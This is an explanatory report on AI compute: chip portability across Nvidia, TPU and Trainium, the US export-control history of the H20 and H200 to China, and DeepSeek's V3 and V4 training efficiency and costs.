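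Anthropic is also trying to depend less on the big cloud providers. In a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners find the sites and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the compute from them for $125.2 billion over five years, Forlini reports. Broadcom is providing part of the money by lending Anthropic up to $42 billion for chip rent at 9% interest, which is added to the debt rather than paid in cash as it falls due, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Anthropic is also helping to design its own inference chip, reportedly with Samsung as manufacturer, according to Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*. Using Samsung would let Anthropic avoid the queue at TSMC, though the chip would still need memory.

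Anthropic's customers felt a shortage partly because of how the company allocated its compute. It spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Anthropic could have loosened its usage limits earlier by running fewer experiments.

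### Running one model on three kinds of chip

Copying a finished model to a different chip is easy. The difficulty is in the software that does the arithmetic.

Researchers write models in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which describes the mathematics without reference to a particular chip. Other software turns each operation into instructions for the hardware. Nvidia's chips use CUDA for this, and researchers usually work in "eager" mode, where each line runs as soon as the program reaches it and they can inspect the result. TPUs use a compiler, XLA, that collects a long series of operations and plans them together. This can produce faster programs, but errors are harder to trace, and changing the model can mean compiling it again.

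Trainium users long had to work in a similar way. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) describes how the old software lacked a proper eager mode and PyTorch's standard tools for spreading a model over many chips, so researchers had to relearn how to write a training program. Amazon has now built a version that works like ordinary PyTorch. In theory, a researcher mainly has to change the device name from "cuda" to "neuron". Google previewed something similar for TPUs in April, according to *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026).

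Compilers don't always find the fastest instructions, so large labs write the most heavily used routines, called kernels, by hand. A kernel written for one make of chip won't run on another, and even two chips from the same designer may need different versions. Google's TPU 8t, for example, has 128 megabytes of on-chip memory and its TPU 8i has 384, so a kernel needs to process numbers in different-sized blocks to run best on each.

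A subtler problem is that the same model gives slightly different probabilities for the next word on different chips. Chips support different short number formats and add numbers in different orders. The order can matter because chips round after each step. If a chip keeps four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each addition is rounded away. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and then 1,001.

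Users rarely notice such differences, but they can disturb reinforcement learning, in which a model writes many answers and training then makes the better ones more likely. Chen and Patel report that Anthropic generates these answers on Trainium. If the training step runs on another kind of chip, both kinds must compute nearly the same probability for each word, or training will adjust the model incorrectly. Engineers therefore need to test every new model on every kind of chip.

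Nvidia and Google also link their chips differently. Nvidia joins 72 GPUs in a rack through switches, so each can reach any other directly. Google connects TPU 8t chips in a three-dimensional grid that wraps around at the edges, and messages pass from neighbour to neighbour. Gupta and Mugazambi calculate that the longest route in a grid of 8 × 8 × 16 chips takes 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 steps. The grid suits training in which chips mostly exchange results with their neighbours. It is slower for mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few specialised parts of the model that may be on any chip, so the TPU 8i uses a layout in which messages take at most seven steps. An engineer who moves a large model from Nvidia chips to TPUs has to work out again which part of the model goes on which chip.

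Forlini reports that Anthropic's prospectus describes software that assigns each job to a suitable kind of chip and took "years of significant investment to build". Each training run most likely uses only one kind of chip, because mixing kinds slows training. This software pays off at Anthropic's size, where cutting the compute bill by 5% would have saved about $500 million in the third quarter of 2026. A lab with a compute budget of $200 million a year would save $10 million a year from the same cut, and might spend more than that on the engineers to build the software.

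### TPU, Trainium and Nvidia chips compared

The table gives each chip's memory, cost and peak 8-bit speed in H100e. The memory figures for Nvidia's and Amazon's chips are the makers' specifications. Nvidia's prices are three-year rental prices from August 2025, which Epoch AI takes from SemiAnalysis. Rental prices have since risen, and they include the cloud company's profit, unlike the costs of ownership given for the other chips. The speed given for the TPU 8t is half its 4-bit peak.

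| Chip | Speed (H100e) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Cost per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.0 | 80 | 3.4 | $1.30 to rent |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 | 186 | 8.0 | $3.30 to rent |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 288 | 8.0 | $3.96 to rent |
| Google TPUv7 | 2.3 | 192 | 7.4 | 44% below GB200 to own |
| Google TPU 8t | 3.2 | 216 | 6.5 | no figure |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 0.7 | 96 | 2.9 | no figure |
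| Amazon Trainium3 | 1.3 | 144 | 4.9 | $1.05 to own |

Google gave the TPU 8t slower memory than the TPUv7, apparently to make it cheaper and easier to manufacture, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. The article also says Nvidia's competing chip has about three times the TPU 8t's raw computing power. Google advertises up to 2.7 times as much training per dollar as with the TPUv7, but Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still lists the new chips as coming soon.

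Chen, Shan and Gao (2026), in *AWS Challenger*, independently compared chips for inference. They replayed recorded sessions of coding agents on servers with different chips and measured how much work each chip did per dollar. Trainium3 beat every chip except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin, at every response speed they tested. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 delivered up to 2.28 times the GB300's performance per dollar, based on a cost of $1.05 per Trainium3 chip, presumably for an hour. The GB300 produced its first word of output sooner.

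The comparison used an openly available model, GLM, so it doesn't show how Claude or Gemini would run. Amazon's engineers also helped SemiAnalysis check its tests of the chip. Still, Trainium3 does only about half as many operations per second as the GB300, and its result shows that peak speed is a poor guide to the cost of inference.

On 1 December, Amazon announced an addition to the range, the Trainium3SR, for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*).

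### Nvidia's share of papers and of capacity

Nvidia's chips are close to a standard in published research. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often AI papers name the chips they used. Based on mentions up to 1 June, it projects 49,339 for the whole of 2026, of which 44,715 (91%) are of Nvidia chips. Mentions of AMD chips nearly doubled, but only to 472, and mentions of TPUs fell by 7% while Google and Anthropic were using more of them than ever.

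Installed capacity is more varied. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia supplied over 13 million of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, or about 65%. Google's TPUs made up about 19%. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026, equivalent to about 920,000 H100e, or nearly 5%. AMD, Huawei and others supplied the rest. The five leading American labs used about as varied a mix of chips as the world as a whole. If DeepMind's mix matches Google's, TPUs, Trainium and AMD chips provided at least 30% of the labs' compute.

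The mix of chips mentioned in papers differs from the mix used at the leading labs because most authors work elsewhere, and the labs publish little about their best models. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, accounts for 6,557 of the mentions, about 13%. A student can buy one and run the same CUDA software as on an H100, whereas TPUs and Trainium have mostly been available only through Google's and Amazon's clouds. This helps Nvidia in the long run because researchers learn on its chips and publish code for them, which a lab that uses TPUs has to adapt before it can try a new method.

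OpenAI's contracts suggest that it will use a wider variety of chips. In July, Air Street Press counted 26 gigawatts of disclosed deals for the company, of which 10 were for Nvidia systems, 6 for AMD chips and 10 for a chip that OpenAI is developing with Broadcom. Few of the non-Nvidia chips were running, so OpenAI's fleet will remain mostly Nvidia for some time.

### How far the chips have become interchangeable

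A large lab can now use the main kinds of chip almost interchangeably to serve a finished model. Anthropic serves customers from several kinds and could quickly add the GPUs at Colossus 1. Liang (2026) argues in *Anthropic's multi-platform AI strategy pressures Nvidia pricing power* that this flexibility weakens Nvidia's power to set prices. Amazon also plans to sell Trainium3 from 2027 to companies that want it in their own data centres, according to *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026).

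Research is harder to move, because researchers constantly change the design of their models and need software that can handle whatever they try. Chen and Patel liked Amazon's new software but ran into bugs, and they judged it "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". Most of Anthropic's compute spending goes to research and development, so this weakness is a bigger problem for it than one would expect from a good inference benchmark. The gap is narrowing, partly because AI coding agents now help write software for new chips. Labs without specialist engineers will probably stay with Nvidia longest.

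The large labs differ more in their supply of chips than in their software. Even Google, which has its own TPUs, is renting Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX. Anthropic probably used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025, but OpenAI has since agreed to use Trainium too, and Amazon has released a large model of its own, Ergo. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". DeepMind doesn't face that risk from an outside company, though it has to compete with the rest of Google for computing capacity.

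A lab that can use four kinds of chip can turn to another supplier when one has none available, as Anthropic did repeatedly in 2026. This gets the lab a larger share of the supply but does not increase the total, because every chip designer is limited by how much TSMC and the memory makers can produce. Using several kinds of chip would not get Chinese labs around the export controls either, because the controls are based on a chip's performance, regardless of who designed it. Even Trainium2, the slowest of Google's and Amazon's chips in the table, has a TPP of about 10,400, more than twice the main limit in the 2023 rule.

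## The H20 and H200: chips licensed for sale to China

A chip designer that wants to sell to China without a licence has to keep its chips below the limits in the American rules. Nvidia did this with the A800, the H800 and the H20, and the US government later extended its controls to each of them. The H200, by contrast, is a standard chip that American customers also buy, and the US government decided to allow its sale to China although it is far above the limits. Few H200s have reached mainland China, mainly because the Chinese government restricted imports, and in November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them.

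### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 controls applied to chips that had both a speed equivalent to a TPP of at least 4,800 and a data rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second on the links to other chips. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, met both criteria, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

The limit on link speed targeted large training runs, in which thousands of chips constantly exchange results. The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so Nvidia could avoid it by getting below one. The A800 was an A100 with its links cut to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800 was an H100 with the same cut. Neither lost any speed on the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI uses. Good engineers could work around the slower links, as the Chinese lab DeepSeek did with its H800s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that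 the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it.

In October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, however slow its links. BIS also set limits on performance density, or TPP per square millimetre of chip, so that designers couldn't get round the TPP limit by splitting one large chip into several small ones. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. A lower tier, with somewhat lighter rules, covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

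Nvidia responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of 2.9, just below both thresholds for the rule's lower tier. It has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but Nvidia kept the H100's full chip-to-chip bandwidth and gave the H20 faster memory, since the rule limited neither.

The table uses rounded figures from Nvidia's specifications. The last column shows whether a chip is within the performance limits of the January 2026 rule, which allows case-by-case review.

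| Chip | TPP | Density | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits | January 2026 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 | over | over | within |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 | passes | over | within |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | over | over | within |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | passes | over | within |
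| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | passes | passes | within |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | over | over | within |

### Why the H20 mattered

Counted in H100e, an H20 is worth only 0.15. For inference it can be the better chip, because a language model writes its answer one token at a time and the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again for each token. For a single user, the highest possible speed is therefore

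tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. Memory bandwidth limits an H20 running this model to at most 57 tokens per second, and an H100 to at most 48. Arithmetic isn't the limit, because each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total, and even the H20 can do 296 trillion per second. The Institute for Progress estimates that the H20 has a 20% advantage over the H100 in inference, which is almost exactly the difference in their memory bandwidth.

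That advantage depends on how many users a chip serves at once. The chip can read the model once and use it for every user's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic grows with each user. The two take equally long when

number of users = peak operations per second ÷ (2 × memory bandwidth in bytes per second)

This gives 37 users for the H20 and 295 for the H100. With more than 37 users, the H20 is limited by its arithmetic speed, and the H100 soon overtakes it. The formula leaves out the intermediate results that a model stores for each conversation, which the chip must read separately for each user. These results grow with the length of the text, so the H20 does best on long conversations and long chains of reasoning.

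By early 2025, developers also needed inference to make models, both for reinforcement learning and for generating synthetic training text. The Institute for Progress argued that the export controls dated from a time when inference played little part in frontier development. A lab could now use H20s to produce training data and keep its faster chips for the training itself.

### The H20 ban and its reversal in 2025

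In April 2025, the Institute for Progress reported that ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. China already had roughly a million. The think tank described the order as more than six times the size of Colossus, then the largest AI cluster, but it was comparing chip counts. The order came to about 194,000 H100e, roughly the size of Colossus. Its memory bandwidth, however, matched that of about 1.55 million H100s. The second figure is eight times the first because H100e measures the order's value for training, while memory bandwidth measures its value for generating text.

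The H20 was below every performance limit, so BIS needed another legal basis to stop the order. The Institute for Progress pointed to a rule against exporting chips for use in Chinese supercomputers. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s in one place would count as a supercomputer, and that the buyers would have had to spread their chips over some 500 data centres to comply. Shortly afterwards, the government used that rule to require a licence for the H20. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and supply orders that it could no longer use.

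The government reversed course that summer and began issuing licences in July. In August the Trump administration said that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they handed over 15% of the proceeds. Nvidia said later that month that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had sold no H20s to China in the quarter that ended in July. Colette Kress, then its finance chief, said sales could reach $5 billion in the following quarter if geopolitical issues receded (Fortune, 2025).

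H20 sales reached about $50 million, according to a summary of Nvidia's results by VectorShift, because the large orders never came. American licences were now available, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia in July over alleged security risks in the H20.

### The H200 decision

According to JD Supra, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the US would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in exchange for a 25% payment to the government. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. It has almost seven times the H20's arithmetic speed and 20% more memory bandwidth, so it is much better for training and at least as good for inference. Trump declined to allow sales of the B30A, a version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip made for China. Chris McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis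 for the Council on Foreign Relations, that the H200 also has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

BIS put the decision into effect in January 2026 with a rule that allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is well within both limits. The MI325X only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000 gigabytes per second, which suggests that BIS set the limits to include it. Nvidia's GB200, with a TPP of about 40,000, is still far above the TPP limit.

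The rule also caps total shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what the maker has shipped of the same chip to customers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the Chinese buyer to screen its own cloud customers, and the exporter must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places. An American laboratory with no financial ties to the parties must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the country.

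TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) says that shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the US before sending them to China. This makes the laboratory test possible and lets the government collect its 25% as an import tariff. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips have to pass through the US.

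BIS seems to have been keen to approve applications. Citing three people with knowledge of the matter, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff for months to speed up H200 approvals.

### What Chinese buyers received

Chinese companies received almost no H200s in the first half of 2026. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was already saying China was "rejecting" the chip when the January rule came out. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because Beijing had blocked the purchases. The US had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May, but on 14 July Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far,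 according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

Beijing then let in a limited number of H200s. The Information reported in July that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some for training, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in August, although the US had cleared each to buy up to 100,000. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland.

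Even 10,000 H200s are useful for training, but at 25% of peak speed they would need more than nine months to match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5.

Regulators told the companies that they could ship other H200s to Hong Kong, which is outside the mainland's customs border. But Hong Kong can't supply enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. About 600,000 H200s were in storage there in early November, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). At 1,453 watts each, Epoch AI's allowance for an H100, they would need about 870 megawatts.

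Less than two weeks later, Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, gave the first official sales figure, $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products (the generation that includes the H200) sold to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. She said Nvidia was no longer shipping them and had included none in its forecast for the next quarter. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive days earlier, and BIS's rule on remote access took effect the week of her announcement. Nvidia also set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

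The reported stockpile is too large to match the sales figure. If Nvidia had sold 600,000 H200s for $2.4 billion, it would have charged only $4,000 each. A server with eight H200s cost about 2 million yuan in China in late 2025, or nearly $40,000 per chip including the rest of the server. At $25,000 to $40,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 60,000 to 96,000 chips. Nvidia might have shipped chips that it had not yet booked as sales, or the two sources might have been wrong about the number. Kress's sales figure is more reliable because companies are legally liable for what they tell investors.

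It also fits the known deliveries better. Several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by November, so perhaps 30,000 to 60,000 had entered the mainland with official approval. Since an H200 counts as one H100e, that is at most about 3% of the compute OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Intermediaries brought in small additional quantities.

Companies in China wanted far more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The RTX PRO 5500 is a workstation chip, and the 2023 rule exempts chips that their makers neither design nor market for data centres, as long as their TPP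 is below 4,800. If Nvidia relies on this exemption, each card provides at most 0.3 H100e, and 3 million cards provide at most 0.9 million H100e.

Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards, twice what Nvidia expected to produce for the whole world in 2027. Nvidia would deliver only about 1% of the orders over the next few months, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order*.

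### The dispute over selling weaker chips

Supporters argue that the sales keep China dependent on American suppliers. Chinese engineers who work on Nvidia's chips write software for CUDA, and orders that go to Nvidia don't go to Huawei. Lutnick said in July 2025 that the US should sell China enough for its developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Kessler argued more mildly in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled H200 sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country".

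Opponents reply that China is so short of compute that imported chips would add to its total without replacing Chinese ones. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could make itself in any year until 2028 or 2029. He assumed that Huawei would make 2 million AI chips in 2026, twice his central estimate. Divided equally among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, the imports would give each company 750,000 chips, enough for a data centre almost three times as powerful as Colossus was when he made the estimate.

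This was a calculation of what large sales would do, not a prediction of them, and actual sales came to about 2% or 3% of that number. The January rule would probably have prevented such large sales anyway. According to McGuire, Huang said that Nvidia would make 4 to 5 million AI chips in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, and separate reports put the Hopper share for 2025 at a fifth. Even if every chip from 2024 and every Hopper from 2025 had been an H200 for an American customer, the 50% cap would have allowed China only about 1.6 million. McGuire's estimate therefore supports a cap on H200 sales more clearly than a complete ban.

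The two sides disagree mainly about whether imported chips replace Chinese ones. In 2026, imports would mostly have added to the domestic supply. Prices tripled and companies ordered millions of workstation cards, which they would have had little reason to do if Huawei could have met their needs. The effect over several years is less clear. Chinese chipmakers need customers to justify new factories, and if Chinese companies could buy all the H200s they wanted, they would have less reason to put up with Huawei's weaker chips and software. Beijing's limits are consistent with this concern, since it let companies use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are at the greatest disadvantage, but tried to keep the large inference market for domestic suppliers.

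Events since mid-2025 have mostly gone against the prediction that sales would keep China dependent on American chips. The prediction assumed that Chinese companies would be free to buy, but Beijing held back purchases of first the H20 and then the much better H200. Huang has said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI data-centre chips fell from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. He blames American restrictions, and the order of events partly supports him. Chinese companies had bought about a million H20s and ordered more before the US ban of April 2025, and Beijing discouraged purchases only afterwards. The ban may have convinced Chinese officials that an American supplier could cut them off at any time. But they had promoted domestic chips for years before that, so uninterrupted H20 sales might only have delayed the move away from Nvidia.

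McGuire also thought that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to obtain better chips, a forecast that has since failed. Washington then offered a much better chip, and Beijing kept out nearly all units for another seven months and most units after that. The only other explanation he considered was that Beijing underestimated its chip shortage. It now looks more likely that Beijing knew about the shortage and accepted it in order to build its own chip industry. Prices suggest he was right that the shortage would persist.

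The Institute for Progress argued that halting H20 sales would free manufacturing capacity for American buyers. At first, the halt mostly created waste, because Nvidia had already made many of the chips and committed to buy parts for more. The argument is stronger for future orders, especially in 2026, when memory and advanced packaging are scarce. If the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong exist, they contain about 85 million gigabytes of HBM that neither American nor Chinese labs are using.

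## DeepSeek: training on chips weakened for export

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, trained its V3 model on H800s, the export version of the H100 with slower links between chips. V3, released in December 2024, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o on a range of benchmarks. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests and set off a fall in American technology shares. Some people took the two models as proof that export controls had failed. Others replied that DeepSeek had bought its chips before the rules tightened, so the controls had not yet had time to work.

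### The V3 run

DeepSeek has published far more about V3 than American labs publish about their best models. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours in total. Pre-training, the main phase, took 2.664 million of those, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant, took only 5,000.

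Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter afterwards:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Spread over 2.788 million hours, that is about 330 trillion operations per second per chip, a third of the H800's 16-bit peak.

The rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the company's engineers, counts 250 billion operations per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule of six. The paper's count and the pre-training hours alone give a speed of 386 trillion operations per second, close to the 385 trillion the engineers measured on the cluster. The published figures are therefore consistent, though this doesn't prove that they are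 true. Outsiders can check the number of parameters, because DeepSeek released the model, but not how many tokens it was trained on or how many chips were running.

A speed of 385 trillion operations per second is 39% of the 16-bit peak, slightly above the 15% to 35% that Denain and Wu assume for training runs in general. The 8-bit peak is the fairer comparison for most of V3's arithmetic, and DeepSeek reached just under 20% of it.

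### How the design saved compute, memory and bandwidth

The largest saving came from the mixture-of-experts design. An ordinary "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token. Most layers of V3 instead contain 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks eight of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute of Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model at 2,448 billion operations per token, almost ten times V3's.

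The design saves arithmetic, but all 671 billion parameters must still be held in memory across many chips, and each token must be sent to the chips that hold its experts. If the router sends too many tokens to a few experts, their chips fall behind and the others sit idle. To balance the load, DeepSeek slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raised those of underused ones. Sending tokens to their experts was a harder problem, because Nvidia had weakened communication between chips in the H800.

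DeepSeek reduced V3's memory use by compressing the intermediate results that the model stores for each conversation into a much shorter list of numbers. They take up about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for the Llama model. For a text of 100,000 tokens, V3 needs 7 of a chip's 80 gigabytes of memory, while Llama needs 52. This mainly helps inference, since one chip can hold more conversations at once. V3 also learned to predict an extra token ahead. This prediction is right 80% to 90% of the time, which lets the model write about 1.8 times as fast.

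Training in 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones doubles the chip's theoretical speed and halves the memory those numbers take up, but 8 bits can express only 256 values. Engineers usually scale a large table of numbers so that the biggest one fits, but a single extreme value then pushes the small ones towards zero. DeepSeek scaled its numbers in small groups instead, so that an extreme value affected only its own group. It also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2% in a test with sums of 4,096 terms, so it moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 terms. It kept the most sensitive parts of the model in longer formats. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of that from 16-bit training.

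Even so, V3 needed about as much time for communication as for arithmetic. If the chips had alternated between the two, they would have done no arithmetic about half the time. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method, DualPipe, that feeds small batches of data into the chain of chips from both ends. Each chip works on one batch while the results of another travel between chips. The method requires the cluster to hold two copies of the parameters and uses up to 20 of each chip's processor cores to move data.

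DeepSeek's routing limit, which sends each token to experts on at most four machines, also reduced network traffic. Each machine holds eight H800s joined by Nvidia's NVLink, which carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction even after being reduced for export. Between machines, each chip has a network connection of only 50 gigabytes per second. The experts of one layer are spread over eight machines, so without the limit a token with eight experts might have to cross this slower network eight times. With the limit, it crosses at most four times, once for each machine, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips inside.

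This works around the slow network between machines, which clusters of H100s have too, although Zhao and colleagues present it as an answer to the H800's limits. The H800's slower links between chips had a more direct effect on DeepSeek's decision to avoid tensor parallelism in training. This common method splits each large multiplication among several chips, which must then exchange results within every layer.

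It is unclear how much of this DeepSeek worked out alone. In January 2026, John Moolenaar, the Republican head of the House committee on China, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). He quoted Nvidia as crediting "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware". The V3 report had used almost the same words a year earlier, so the phrase is weak evidence of who did the work. Chipmakers often help large customers tune their software, and the H800 was a legal product when Nvidia sold it.

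These methods don't depend on the H800, and DeepSeek published them, so an American lab can use them on a much larger fleet of chips. Epoch AI points out that if a method helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in compute remains tenfold.

### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour and got $5.576 million. The V3 report states that this leaves out earlier research and experiments on the design and the data. The figure also excludes salaries and isn't what DeepSeek paid for hardware. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million. DeepSeek also used a model from the R1 series to train V3 to reason during post-training, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted for that stage almost certainly don't include developing the R1-series model.

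Spending at other labs gives a rough idea of the missing research costs. Denain and Wu found that final runs took between 10% and 23% of research compute spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. If the same was true of DeepSeek, it spent $24 million to $56 million on research compute in the period leading to V3. The real figure could be lower, because DeepSeek tested each method on small models before trying it at scale and then did one full run without having to go back to an earlier version.

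The $5.6 million figure is an unsurprising price for one final training run. Denain and Wu's assumptions give $4 million to $18 million for a run of 3.3 × 10^24 operations. V3 was cheap mostly because it needed few operations, and its cost per operation was near the low end of normal. Much of the surprise in early 2025 came from comparing the $5.6 million with American labs' entire budgets.

### R1 and o1

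DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. In a later Nature article, DeepSeek put the cost of this step at $294,000, which again excludes the base model and the experiments.

Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations in total, most of them to train V3. Its estimate for o1 is ten times as high, at 4 × 10^25, but it calls that figure a "speculative guesstimate". The o1 estimate assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that the later training added relatively little. Epoch AI gives no range for either figure. If the o1 estimate is off by up to a factor of three in either direction, R1 used between about a third and a thirtieth of o1's compute. R1 probably needed less compute than o1, but nobody outside OpenAI can say that it needed a tenth as much.

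DeepSeek could also skip some experiments because OpenAI had already shown, in September 2024, that a model could learn to reason at length in this way. Several labs followed OpenAI within months. Epoch AI also considers many claims about R1's low cost overstated.

### V4 and the shortage of compute

DeepSeek's next large step was V4, which it released as a preview in the spring of 2026. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the larger version, V4-Pro, as having 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It trained on 33 trillion tokens:

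6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 operations

That is three times V3's training compute and about a sixth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released the previous August. The V3 cluster would have needed more than five months to do that much computation.

The engineers dropped the limit of four machines per token and instead divided the experts into waves, so that the tokens for one wave travel while the chips compute the previous one. They calculate that each gigabyte per second of bandwidth supports 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip working at V3's rate of 385 trillion operations per second would therefore need 63 gigabytes per second. The H800's weakened NVLink provides more than three times that in each direction, although a single network connection, at 50 gigabytes per second, falls a little short. A limit on the links between chips, like the one in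 the October 2022 rule, would hardly slow such a model if most of its traffic stayed on NVLink.

When a conversation reaches one million tokens, V4-Pro also uses a tenth as much memory to store it as its predecessor, V3.2, and does 27% as many operations for each new token.

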